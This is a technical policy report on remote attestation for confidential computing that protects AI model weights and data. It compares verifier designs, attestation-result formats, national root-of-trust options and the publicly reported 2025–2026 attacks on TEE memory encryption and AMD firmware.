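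Running Veraison or Trustee in-house avoids the problem but requires staff to update the software and collect every vendor's data. An outside verifier also learns about its users' machines. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) warn in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* that a malicious verifier could use attestation to extract measurements, permanent identifiers and other details that a machine's owner would not otherwise disclose.

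The developer can still keep the final decision by running only the key broker, the service that releases the model's keys. NVIDIA's reference design lists the broker separately from the verifier in *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*.

### TrustMee: evidence that names its own checking program

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues designed TrustMee so that a verifier needs no platform-specific code of its own. The evidence arrives with the name of a small program that can check it. AMD, for example, could write and sign one program for its reports, and every TrustMee verifier could use it. The programs use WebAssembly, a portable code format that browser makers developed for running untrusted code.

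A check has six steps:

1. The machine sends its ordinary evidence and an identifier for the checking program. It can also send the program itself and the vendor's certificates.
2. The verifier looks for the program in its cache. If it isn't there, the verifier uses the copy in the message or downloads one from a public registry.
3. The verifier hashes the program and looks for a signature on it.
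4. It runs the program in a sandbox that limits how much the program can compute. The program has no network access unless a trusted key signed it.
5. The program checks the evidence's signature and certificates, then returns the claims it found.
6. The verifier compares the claims with its policy and signs a result that includes the program's hash and the signer's public key.

An attacker could submit a program that approves everything, so the policy must list the accepted programs or signers for each platform. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could falsely report that it had checked an Intel quote, and the verifier would apply Intel's policy to the result.

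A policy that specifies a program's exact hash has to change with every update. If the policy specifies only a signer, such as AMD, updates work automatically, but an attacker could submit an old version with a known bug. The verifier therefore has to enforce expiry dates and revocation for the signatures.

The researchers tested five programs on the same unmodified verifier. Three check evidence from AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel's older SGX. A fourth reads the policy that controls which containers (packaged applications) and commands a confidential virtual machine may run. Trustee reports only a hash of this policy, whereas TrustMee's program lists the permitted containers, commands and debugging settings. This list is closer to the evidence about agent components sought in the British call for information. The fifth checks a record of the path a running program took through its code,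 but the researchers did not tie that record to a hardware report.

They did not test Arm or NVIDIA evidence. They expect Arm's CCA to work because someone could package its verification library in the same way. They also combined only layers of one machine, such as a container policy and the processor beneath it, not a processor with a GPU.

### TrustMee's speed and what its users must trust

Checking an AMD report took 3.67 times as long in TrustMee as in Trustee's native code. Most of the difference came from running cryptography in WebAssembly. When the program could call the verifier's own cryptographic functions, the check took 1.47 times as long as in native code, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds.

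TrustMee was 3.3% faster than Trustee for TDX and 6.7% faster for SGX, but only because it replaced Intel's verification library with a faster one. Compared with native code that used the same faster library, it was 3.17 times slower for TDX and 2.7 times slower for SGX.

These figures are averages of 50 runs on one server. They exclude network time and apply when the verifier already has the program in memory. A verifier must also compile each program the first time it is used, which took about half a second for AMD and a quarter of a second for TDX. A developer who releases a key once, when a machine starts, would hardly notice such delays, but they would matter more to a service that attests every new connection.

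In TrustMee, an approved program can still produce wrong results about its own platform, for instance by skipping a revocation check. The sandbox should stop it from affecting other platforms or stealing the key that signs results. That protection depends on Wasmtime, the software that runs the programs, and on its compiler. The compiler has had two publicly listed flaws that could have let a program escape the sandbox on ordinary server processors.

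TrustMee also leaves open who decides which signers to trust. A British operator would no longer have to write a parser for each chip, but it would have to choose between a program from AMD and one from an independent project. If it chose AMD's, AMD would supply the chip, the chip's endorsement and the code that checks both.

Ahmad had already built a prototype of the idea on Veraison for AMD reports (*Multi-Platform Attestation Verification*, 2024). The later version runs on Trustee, and its designers suggest a Veraison plugin so that both verifiers could use the same programs. They also suggest that an operator could keep native code for the most common chips and use TrustMee for new or rare ones. The maker of a new accelerator could then support every such verifier by publishing one program.

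### Two drafts for a common result

TrustMee signs its results in the EAT Attestation Result (EAR) format, which *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines as a profile of the Entity Attestation Token. The scores inside an EAR come from a second draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI) (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), which defines eight that together make up a "trustworthiness vector".

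| Score | What the verifier has judged |
|---|---|
| instance-identity | Whether it recognises this particular device and knows of no compromise |
| configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities |
| executables | Whether the code in memory is approved |
| file-system | Whether the stored files are approved |
| hardware | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine, and whether they have known flaws |
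| runtime-opaque | Whether the host can see into the machine's memory |
| storage-opaque | Whether the machine encrypts its stored secrets |
| sourced-data | Whether the data it uses came from attested machines |

Each score is a whole number in one of four tiers. "Affirming" (2 to 31) means that the verifier accepts this aspect of the machine, "warning" (32 to 95) that it found a problem, and "contraindicated" (96 to 127) that it found the machine untrustworthy in this respect. "None" (-1 to 1) means that the verifier made no judgement. Scores below -1 are also divided among the first three tiers, but are used for reasons that the standard does not define.

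The number also gives the reason. A hardware score of 32 means that the hardware and firmware are genuine but have known vulnerabilities, while 97 means that the verifier does not recognise hardware that it should. A key server that does not recognise a particular number can still act on the tier the number falls in.

Voit and colleagues deliberately kept the list short, including only states that could lead a relying party to a different decision. They argue that verifiers with many similar scores to choose from would support different ones, and each relying party would have to reconcile them.

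### A processor that passes and a GPU that draws a warning

Suppose a server's processor is fully patched but its GPU runs genuine firmware with a published flaw. A verifier might issue this result, shown before signing:

```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:ietf.org,2026:rats/ear#04",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "ear_verifier_id": {
    "developer": "https://verifier.example",
    "build": "1.4.0"
  },
  "ear_status": "warning",
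  "submods": {
    "CPU": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "instance-identity": 2,
        "executables": 3,
        "hardware": 2,
        "runtime-opaque": 2
      },
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids":
        [ "https://verifier.example/policy/cpu/7" ]
    },
    "GPU": {
      "ear_status": "warning",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "instance-identity": 2,
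        "hardware": 32
      },
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids":
        [ "https://verifier.example/policy/gpu/3" ]
    }
  }
}
```

The "iat" number is the time of issue, noon on 1 December 2026. The processor's scores are all affirming. Its executables score of 3 means it loaded only approved code during boot, while a 2 would have covered code loaded after boot as well. The GPU's hardware score of 32 limits its status to "warning", because a component's status can be no better than its worst score. The overall status can be no better than the worst component's, so the whole server gets a warning.

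The developer's key server could refuse every machine whose overall status is below "affirming", but then the developer could not use this machine until the operator updated the GPU. Alternatively, the key server could read the separate entries and release the key for a less valuable model while withholding the key for the developer's best one. The draft profile for TDX and NVIDIA GPUs rules out this second option because it treats trust as all-or-nothing.

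None of the eight scores covers the connection between the processor and the GPU. An EAR can include a map of which components belong to which, but the map is only the verifier's description, so the key server would need a separate claim that the verifier had checked the binding.

"Affirming" can also cover less than it appears to. Fossati and colleagues include a sample result for an Arm machine in which the confidential virtual machine has the status "affirming" but only one score, for its identity. They explain that its software has no score because the verifier may not have the customer's reference values. The relying party is supposed to finish the check. A key server that reads only the status could release a key to software that nobody has approved.

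### The same score from different checks

Suppose verifier A only checks that a GPU's firmware matches the hash NVIDIA published for that version, while verifier B also looks up the version in NVIDIA's security notices. Both give a GPU with current firmware a hardware score of 2. If NVIDIA announces a flaw in that version the following week, B's score becomes 32 while A's remains 2. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show a key server whether the verifier checked for known flaws.

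A's score of 2 fits AR4SI's definition, which requires only that the hardware has passed the checks needed to show that it is genuine or supported. AR4SI reserves 32 for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities, but A has no information about the flaw. Voit and colleagues leave each verifier to publish what it evaluates, and they put proof of how it reached a score outside the draft's scope.

A score also hides lesser problems. The verifier must give each aspect one number from the worst tier that applies, so a machine with one known firmware flaw and a machine with five can both score 32.

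EAR has two optional fields that restore some of this information. One lists identifiers for the policies that the verifier applied, as in the example above. An identifier only names a policy, so the key server's owner needs to have read the policy itself. The other field contains the complete original evidence, which an auditor or a second verifier could check again. Including the evidence makes the result larger and reveals details about the machine that its operator may want to keep private.

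The verifier's identifier is less useful here, because it identifies the software's developer and version. Two organisations that run the same version of Veraison under different policies would have the same identifier, and only their signing keys would distinguish them.

A national scheme that accepted results from several verifiers would have to standardise more than the format of those results. It could make the policy field mandatory, publish the approved policies, and test each verifier on sample evidence with agreed scores. Without such tests, the vendors' different meanings of "up to date" would become differences between verifiers, which would be harder to see.

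The drafts are not ready for this role. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2021) posted the working group's first version of AR4SI in December 2021. Version 9 lapsed in February 2026, and Voit and colleagues posted version 10 in May. The security section was still a placeholder in the May versions of both drafts. The Veraison project's software for producing and reading EARs was at the alpha stage or earlier. Both drafts had newer versions by late November 2026, but the IETF listed neither as in last call.

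### Several verifiers for one server

Few organisations could maintain checks for every processor, GPU and network card in a data centre. Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* how several verifiers could share the work. They point out that the mix of hardware changes whenever an operator installs new parts, and that a vendor may not want to reveal its reference values to someone else's verifier. Today's verifiers, they write, are a mixture of services from component manufacturers and system assemblers, along with local verifiers.

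In the hierarchical pattern, one lead verifier coordinates the others. For a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the lead verifier would receive the combined evidence and split it. It might send the AMD report to a Veraison installation and the GPU report to NVIDIA's service. Each would return a signed partial result. The lead verifier would check the signatures, apply any policy of its own and sign a combined result. The developer would need a trust anchor only for the lead verifier.

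Only the lead verifier receives both reports in this arrangement, so it would also have to confirm that the GPU was attached to that processor.

In the cascaded pattern, the first verifier checks the parts of the evidence it can evaluate, then passes the evidence and its partial result to the next verifier. The last verifier combines the results and sends them back along the chain. The developer may contact any verifier in the chain and must trust all of them.

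Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure, because a compromised one could approve any machine. They require it to store its keys in a secure environment and recommend that outsiders be able to audit it. In a chain, any compromised verifier can delay the evidence, leak it or insert a false partial result. Signatures on the evidence and on each partial result would expose later tampering, but not a verifier that issued a false result for its own part.

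A hierarchy of verifiers would let a British lead verifier start with the vendors' services and gradually replace them with its own checks, while developers kept the same trust anchor. Until it replaced NVIDIA's service, an outage there would prevent it from verifying the GPU.

The draft covers only how verifiers are arranged. It leaves message formats to other documents, along with how a lead verifier finds the right component verifiers.

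### TRACE

An attestation result describes a machine at one moment. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines such a result with a record of what an AI agent ran, so that an auditor can check it later. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which announced the contribution in August 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

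A TRACE record is a signed Entity Attestation Token. The sample on the project's software page, *TRACE*, describes an agent that processes payments, and records:

- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the type of TEE and the measurement it reported
- a hash of the policy that governed the agent, and whether the system enforced it
- how sensitive the data was
- the number of times the agent used outside tools, and a hash of the transcript
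- where the software was built
- the verifier's status for the machine, with links to the verifier and its policy
- the record's entry in a public log

The record contains only a hash of the tool transcript, so an auditor would have to get the transcript elsewhere and check it against the hash. A matching record could show that an approved agent ran under an approved policy, but not that its decisions were correct.

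TRACE does not translate the vendors' measurements, so an auditor would still need AMD's rules to interpret the measurement in the sample. Only the verifier's judgement would look the same for every vendor. The sample gives that judgement as one word, "affirming", without the eight scores, so the link to the verifier's policy matters even more than in an EAR.

TRACE, which AMD and Intel support, is one of the few formats in this field that competing processor makers have developed together. NVIDIA and Arm, the other two companies named in the consortium's proposal, are not among its developers. The first version nevertheless supports NVIDIA's H100, but its list of current and planned platforms does not include Arm's CCA.

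There is little evidence that TRACE works in practice. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use it. The software page links to an implementation for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware but gives no test results. In June, the page described TRACE as a developer preview that might change in incompatible ways before version 1.0.

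### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released a second specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, which covers the release of a model's decryption key. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that it is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, including clouds that must stay within one country. The developer signs the manifest, which records the conditions a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that it "protects the model from the customer". The British call for information described something similar as digital rights management for models.

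A key broker makes the usual checks on evidence from the processor and, if the manifest requires it, from the GPU. The evidence also covers a public key created for that launch. If everything matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that software can read it.

The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. This could stop the broker from releasing the key again, but a machine that had already decrypted the weights would keep them in memory until it shut down or deleted them.

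The broker reads each vendor's evidence in its existing format, so the manifest needs no agreement among chip makers. OPAQUE is the only backer Pogorelec names, so the manifest has much less industry support than TRACE.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence than TRACE's developers have offered, although it comes from the company itself. OPAQUE's description also does not make clear whether any test tied a GPU to the processor that controlled it.

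Outsiders cannot reproduce those runs with the public demonstration, because it runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 checks, all using artificial root certificates, and it skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. As Pogorelec points out, a pass shows that the code follows its own rules, and a developer would need to test it separately on the machines they planned to use.

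## What a unified root of trust could be, design by design

A shared report format could not by itself provide the Confidential Computing Consortium's "unified root of trust", because each chip's certificates would still lead to its own manufacturer's root. OpenPRoT's firmware, for example, produces the same standard token on any hardware, but OpenPRoT's specification leaves the certificate chain and the signing key to the chip's manufacturer.

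A unified root of trust would therefore need a shared element other than the report format. This could be the list of manufacturers that British organisations accept, the authority that vouches for individual machines, the verifier, or the circuit inside each chip that creates its keys.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to read its patients' scans. It rents a confidential virtual machine from a British cloud company whose servers have AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The hospital's key server releases the key to the encrypted scans only after attestation. BT and Nscale plan to build clouds of roughly this kind, in "sovereign" AI data centres with NVIDIA hardware at three BT sites, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Today, the hospital or its chosen verifier must obtain AMD's and NVIDIA's root certificates and decide for itself whether to accept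 them.

### A state-published list of manufacturers' roots

The government could publish a signed list of acceptable root certificates, much as some states do for electronic passports. AMD and NVIDIA would keep their private root keys and continue to certify their own chips. The government would hold only the key used to sign the list.

Verification would hardly change. The hospital's verifier would follow the same certificate chains as now, but it would check each chain's root against the government's list instead of against certificates that the hospital's staff had chosen.

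The list would have more entries than there are vendors. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a separate root certificate for each processor generation, valid for 25 years. The government would have to add an entry for every new generation, but it could remove one generation and leave the others in place. Arm chips that use raw public keys have no root certificate to list, so the government would have to name the registries that supply their keys.

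A small team could probably maintain such a list, which makes this the cheapest design. Deciding what a manufacturer must do to get on the list, and when to remove one, would be harder.

The list would also change the least. AMD could still certify any key it chose, even one outside a genuine chip, and the hospital would accept it. A genuine AMD server in an attacker's garage would also still pass. The government could act alone only by removing a root, which would stop every machine that depended on it, including the hospital's.

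### A second certificate for each machine

A national authority, or one for a sector such as health, could issue certificates for individual machines in addition to the manufacturer's. The hospital would require AMD's certificate to show that the chip is genuine and the authority's to show that the machine belongs to an approved cloud company.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, works this way on processors from several vendors. An organisation certifies the machines it manages, and a verifier checks the certificate alongside the usual evidence:

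1. The organisation collects the attestation report or vendor certificate that contains the chip's permanent identifier, and checks it against the vendor's root.
2. It extracts the identifier. TEE Anchor's software can do this for Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA.
3. It puts the identifier and the type of TEE into an ordinary X.509 certificate, the standard kind that websites use, and signs it with a key that chains to its own root.
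4. When a machine later asks for a secret, the verifier checks its evidence in the normal way. It then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two identifiers.

If the identifiers differ, the evidence came from another machine. Sakurai used the identifier rather than the chip's signing key because signing keys change with each security update, so the organisation would have to issue new certificates every time.

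The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, or 36% of the ordinary verification time. On SGX it added about 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5% because ordinary verification included a call to Microsoft's remote verifier. Sakurai ran each measurement at least 200 times. Registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. The CCA evidence came from an emulator, so the result shows that the tool can read Arm's format but not that the scheme works on Arm hardware. Sakurai has not yet deployed TEE Anchor across a working data centre and leaves open how verifiers would obtain the certificates.

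AMD's design lets the cloud company blank the chip identifier in attestation reports, so the hospital's contract would have to forbid this. Sakurai argues that a forged report would fail even if an attacker had stolen a chip's signing key, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to one chip. That is true of AMD's VCEK but not of its VLEK, whose certificate names only a cloud company, so a forger with a stolen VLEK could write any chip identifier into the report. The hospital should therefore insist on reports signed with the VCEK.

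### Other ways to show who runs a machine

AMD, Intel and several research groups have their own answers to the same problem.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, under its own root | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and, in emulation, CCA | A prototype that does not cover GPUs |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for an enrolled cloud company | SEV-SNP | Identifies the company but not the machine |
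| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or an issuer acting for it | SGX and TDX | No built-in way to revoke a single endorsement |
| TPM-based schemes | The cloud company, which certifies a TPM's key | Machines with a physical or virtual TPM | The TPM becomes another component to trust |

AMD derives a separate VLEK for each combination of cloud company, processor generation and firmware version, so a British authority could not issue these keys itself. The authority could at most ask AMD to enrol it, and Sakurai reads AMD's documents as offering VLEKs only to cloud providers.

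Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements leave more room for an outside authority. Bronk and colleagues separate the issuer, who signs the endorsement, from the owner it names, so a British authority could sign endorsements that name cloud companies as owners. The draft leaves the choice of trusted issuers to each deployment, and a national scheme could set one choice for everyone.

Withdrawing an endorsement is harder, because the draft has no mechanism to revoke one early and Intel's tool gives each one a default lifetime of five years. An issuer can choose a shorter lifetime, or put a group of machines under one intermediate certificate and revoke the whole group. An owner who sells a server can also reset it, which gives it a new identifier that the old endorsement does not match. In TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke a single machine's certificate without waiting for the vendor.

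The TPM-based schemes include Data Center Execution Assurance, in which the TEE's report authenticates a virtual TPM and the cloud company certifies the TPM's master key. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own and are slow, taking about 300 milliseconds to produce a signed statement if virtual and 550 if physical. The delay would hardly matter to a hospital that releases one key when a machine starts. The stronger objection is that a TPM adds another component that could have flaws.

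### From a company's certificate to a national one

TEE Anchor assumes that an organisation certifies its own machines and guards them well. A national authority would be certifying other companies' machines, so it would need a way to know where they were. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members jointly run a registry linking chip identifiers to locations, uses expensive methods for this. According to Sakurai, these methods include witnesses who visit the machine and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority of members must approve each addition to the registry.

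A national authority could reduce the work by certifying each cloud company's signing key and letting the company certify its own machines. The authority would then audit the company's sites and records. It could revoke one machine's certificate, or revoke the company's and exclude its whole fleet. But a dishonest company could register machines outside its data centres until an audit caught it.

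The hospital's GPUs need a separate arrangement because TEE Anchor, the VLEK and Intel's endorsements apply only to CPUs. The Open Compute Project is developing a way for parties other than the manufacturer to issue identity certificates for a device's keys. NVIDIA's GPUs use the SPDM protocol for attestation. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-source hardware group, SPDM previously had no standard commands for issuing these certificates, so operators had to build a separate integration for each vendor. In the new specification, a device's certificate request ties the new key to the device's existing identity and measured state. Early adopters can send these requests as vendor-defined messages, and the project expects SPDM 1.5 to include them. The hospital would still have to wait for NVIDIA to implement the commands.

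These certificates cover a key rather than an identifier, so they stop working if the key changes. They also work without the manufacturer's certificate once the device has enrolled, which gives the authority more independence but removes a safeguard. If the hospital checked only the authority's certificate, the state could get a fake chip accepted by itself. Requiring both certificates prevents this and also stops AMD from getting an unregistered machine accepted.

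AMD could still act alone by refusing to certify new keys, which would eventually stop the hospital's machines from passing attestation. The state could exclude any machine immediately.

The scheme would need very little computation, but the authority would have to guard its root key, audit data centres and record every server that a company buys, moves or sells. *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023), a white paper on provisioning device certificates, warns that even component manufacturers may lack the facilities and expertise for this work, and that complex supply chains need a system for tracking ownership. The records would also be sensitive. Bronk and colleagues point out that anyone who receives an ownership endorsement can link the machine to its owner, so a public register would show competitors how many servers a company had.

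### A national verifier whose results everyone accepts

A public body could run a verifier and sign its results with a national key. AMD and NVIDIA would keep their root keys. Of the four designs, only this one would give the hospital a single trust anchor, the verifier's public key.

The verifier would check the evidence from both chips and the link between them, then sign one result. The hospital's key server would compare that result with its own policy before releasing the key to the scans.

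Sakurai contrasts TEE Anchor with SPIRE, an open-source system in which a central server attests each machine and issues it an identity. Other services accept that identity without checking the evidence, so they must trust the server completely. With TEE Anchor, each verifier checks the vendor's evidence itself.

A national verifier would concentrate trust in the same way, since the state, or anyone who stole the verifier's signing key, could approve any machine. The hospital could limit this risk by requiring the original evidence with each result and checking a sample against AMD's and NVIDIA's roots. That would catch a false result only if it was in the sample, and the hospital would again need the vendors' certificates and software to read their reports.

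The state could also immediately refuse a machine, a firmware version or a whole cloud company. The manufacturers would keep all their existing powers. If AMD certified a false key, for example, the verifier would probably accept it.

The verifier would need no changes to chips, but would need permanent staff to maintain its software and data, and enough spare capacity to avoid failures that would stop every hospital from releasing keys. It would also compete with existing services such as Intel's, which a Google manager quoted on Intel's page calls free. British organisations would need a reason to prefer the national verifier, such as its independence from chip makers, or the government would have to require its use.

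### A common, open block inside every chip

The last design would standardise the hardware that creates and protects a chip's keys. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into a processor, GPU or drive. It measures the firmware that the chip loads and signs statements about that firmware. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's engineering blog. Anyone can read the circuit design and firmware.

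OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust that companies can buy as a finished chip or manufacture themselves. The first version went on sale in Chromebooks in March 2026, and Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Nuvoton manufactures the chip. lowRISC, a non-profit that began at the University of Cambridge, maintains the design.

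Neither project replaces the manufacturers' roots with a common one. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification has the manufacturer sign a certificate in the factory for each chip's permanent identity. With Caliptra, an AMD chip's certificate would still chain to AMD's root and an NVIDIA chip's to NVIDIA's. The hospital's verifier would still need both roots, but both chips would create their keys by the same published method.

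The owner of a chip gets more control than usual, however. In Caliptra, the owner can permanently write random data into one of two slots, which gives the chip a second identity. An attacker who had copied the chip's factory secret before then could not work out the new identity's key. The owner can certify this identity under its own root and then refuse any other. Caliptra's firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's. OpenTitan's security overview describes a similar separation of roles, in which the manufacturer endorses the hardware and the owner can anchor the attestation chain in a root of its choice. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* adds that an owner who does this should keep a register linking the two identities, so that it can act if the manufacturer revokes a certificate.

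This could reduce a manufacturer's power to cut off its customers. A Caliptra chip signs the certificates for its own firmware-dependent keys, and these chain to the identity that the owner registered. Unlike with AMD's VCEK, a firmware update therefore does not require a new certificate from the manufacturer, although the manufacturer must still sign the firmware. The hospital would benefit only if AMD linked its reports on virtual machines to the Caliptra identity, a choice that Caliptra's narrow scope leaves to AMD.

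### How far open designs can be checked

British specialists could examine Caliptra's published code instead of relying on a vendor's description. Bryankel reports that outside firms use mathematical methods to verify each release, and that the project publishes its tests and results. This fits the UK government's call for information, which mentions formal methods as one approach to attestation it wanted to explore.

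A published design doesn't prove that a factory built the same circuit, so someone also has to test the chips. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan before its use in Chromebooks and servers, and the findings led to several improvements, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The institute is now an official partner of the project, but its tests still provide evidence that reading the code cannot. The Caliptra specification leaves factory security to the manufacturer. According to the specification, an attacker in the supply chain could have obtained a manufacturer's certificate for their own key with version 1.0. Version 2.0 protects the certificate request.

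The open block is also a small part of a chip. An auditor could examine how an NVIDIA GPU measured its firmware and still have no access to most of that firmware.

### Who controls the open block and what it costs

Britain would have little formal say over Caliptra. Its four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and control the trademark, according to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* (2025). Intel and Arm are not founders. The licence lets anyone use and change the design, so the government could commission its own version, but AMD and NVIDIA would not have to build it into their chips. China went further and wrote a national standard for its own security chip.

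Large buyers have more influence. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early report based on conversations with engineers, expected Microsoft and Google to demand the block in all processors, network chips and storage controllers for their data centres. Britain could add the same demand to its own contracts, which would probably reinforce a change those companies had already started.

The circuitry is small for a data centre processor. Bryankel puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. Time is the larger obstacle. OpenTitan began work in 2018, according to its project page, and its first chips reached customers in 2026. The hospital would also have to wait for its cloud company to replace its servers, because no update can add a circuit to an existing chip.

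### The four designs in one table

| | List of roots | Machine certificates | National verifier | Open block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing keys | Vendors hold their roots, and the state signs the list | Vendors hold their roots, and an authority holds a second root | Vendors hold their roots, and the verifier signs results | Vendors certify chips, and owners can add their own root |
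| What the hospital's side checks | AMD's and NVIDIA's chains, against the list | The same chains, plus a certificate for each machine | One signed result | AMD's and NVIDIA's chains, plus any owner's certificate |
| What a vendor can do alone | Get a false chip accepted, or stop certifying chips | Stop certifying chips | Get a false chip accepted, or stop certifying chips | Get a false chip accepted, unless the owner's certificate is also required |
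| What the state can do alone | Exclude a vendor or a processor generation | Exclude a machine or a company | Approve or exclude any machine | Inspect the design and require it in public contracts |
| Main cost | Deciding whom to admit | Audits and ownership records | Permanent staff and reliable service | Years of development and new hardware |

### Three problems at the hospital's cloud

Suppose an attacker buys a genuine AMD server with an NVIDIA GPU, installs the approved software and diverts the hospital's connection to that server. The list of roots would not help, because both chips have valid certificates. A machine certificate would stop the attack, because the authority never registered that processor. A national verifier would stop the attack only if it also kept a register of approved machines. An open block would not help unless the hospital also required an owner's certificate.

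Suppose the authority discovers that staff at one data centre have tampered with servers. With a list of roots, it could act only by removing AMD's or NVIDIA's certificates, which would shut down honest clouds too. With machine certificates, it could revoke just the affected servers, and the hospital's verifier would reject them once it received the new revocation list. A national verifier could refuse them immediately, provided it could identify them. Neither revoking nor refusing the servers would recover scans they had already decrypted.

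Finally, AMD might stop issuing certificates to British customers. Under the list, the machine certificates or the national verifier, the hospital's processors could then pass only until their next security update changed their signing keys. TEE Anchor would not help, because its verifier needs AMD's certificate before it can rely on the chip identifier. Processors could keep passing after an update only if they tied their reports to an identity the owner had already registered, as Caliptra would allow. AMD would still have to supply and sign the new firmware.

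A national verifier that required machine certificates would handle the attacker's server and the tampered data centre, and the hospital would still need only one public key. The verifier would have to keep a list of vendors' roots anyway, so publishing it would take little extra work and would let the hospital check the verifier's work. Coverage would be incomplete at first, because processors could have machine certificates before GPUs did. This design would also leave Britain dependent on AMD and NVIDIA for new certificates and firmware.

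## When a vendor's keys or chips are compromised

A scheme that accepts chips from four vendors also has to keep working when a vendor's security fails. An attacker might steal one chip's key, exploit a flaw in a whole generation of processors, obtain a manufacturer's root key, or find a bug in a verifier that everyone uses. In 2025 and 2026, researchers stole attestation keys from Intel machines and found a flaw in one generation of AMD processors that a firmware update cannot remove.

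### The physical attacks of 2025

The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks extract secrets that memory encryption should hide. Both require someone to attach a small device to the server's memory. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before storing it there, but under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Sakurai identifies this as a major root cause of both attacks.

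The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its device costs less than 50 euros. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that TEE.fail takes about $1,000 and 15 minutes.

On Intel's SGX and TDX, the attestation keys are in main memory, so an attacker who defeats the memory encryption can steal a key and sign false evidence. TEE.fail forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed with Intel's best status, "up to date". AMD's notice about TEE.fail mentions only a loss of confidentiality for SEV-SNP. Battering RAM can undermine attestation as well as expose data, according to The Hacker News (2025).

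An attacker with one vulnerable server can attack anyone who accepts attestation reports from every genuine chip. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but, at the time of writing, had not signed a statement of which TDX chips it owned. An attestation quote from a server in someone's basement could therefore look the same as one from a Google data centre. A register of approved machines, such as TEE Anchor, would expose the substitution.

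### The vendors' replies and the prospects of a hardware fix

Intel, AMD and Arm told the Battering RAM researchers that physical attacks were outside their products' threat models. Intel kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation.

The replies are consistent with these limits, which the vendors had published beforehand. They are still unsatisfactory for a developer who rents machines, because the TEE is meant to keep out the cloud provider, which can open the server more easily than anyone else.

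AMD has occasionally gone further than its threat model requires. In December 2025 it released fixes for a different physical attack, which could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the fixes "defense-in-depth" measures. Vendors may therefore fix a physical attack when a firmware update is enough, but firmware can't change how the memory encryption works.

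Battering RAM says a full defence would need a fundamental redesign. Current designs can protect much larger memories because they leave out checks that data is fresh. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

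Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that Intel says adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode probably would not stop TEE.fail, which reads encrypted memory without altering it. Even a complete redesign would protect only new chips, so a British scheme would have to rely on guarded buildings for years.

### A software attack on AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An administrator can carry out this attack remotely, so guarding the building does not prevent it. With the secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so a signature from a Milan chip no longer proves that its firmware is recent.

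AMD said that in 2021 it mitigated the flaw behind the attack's first step. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, it says the step does not work on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first.

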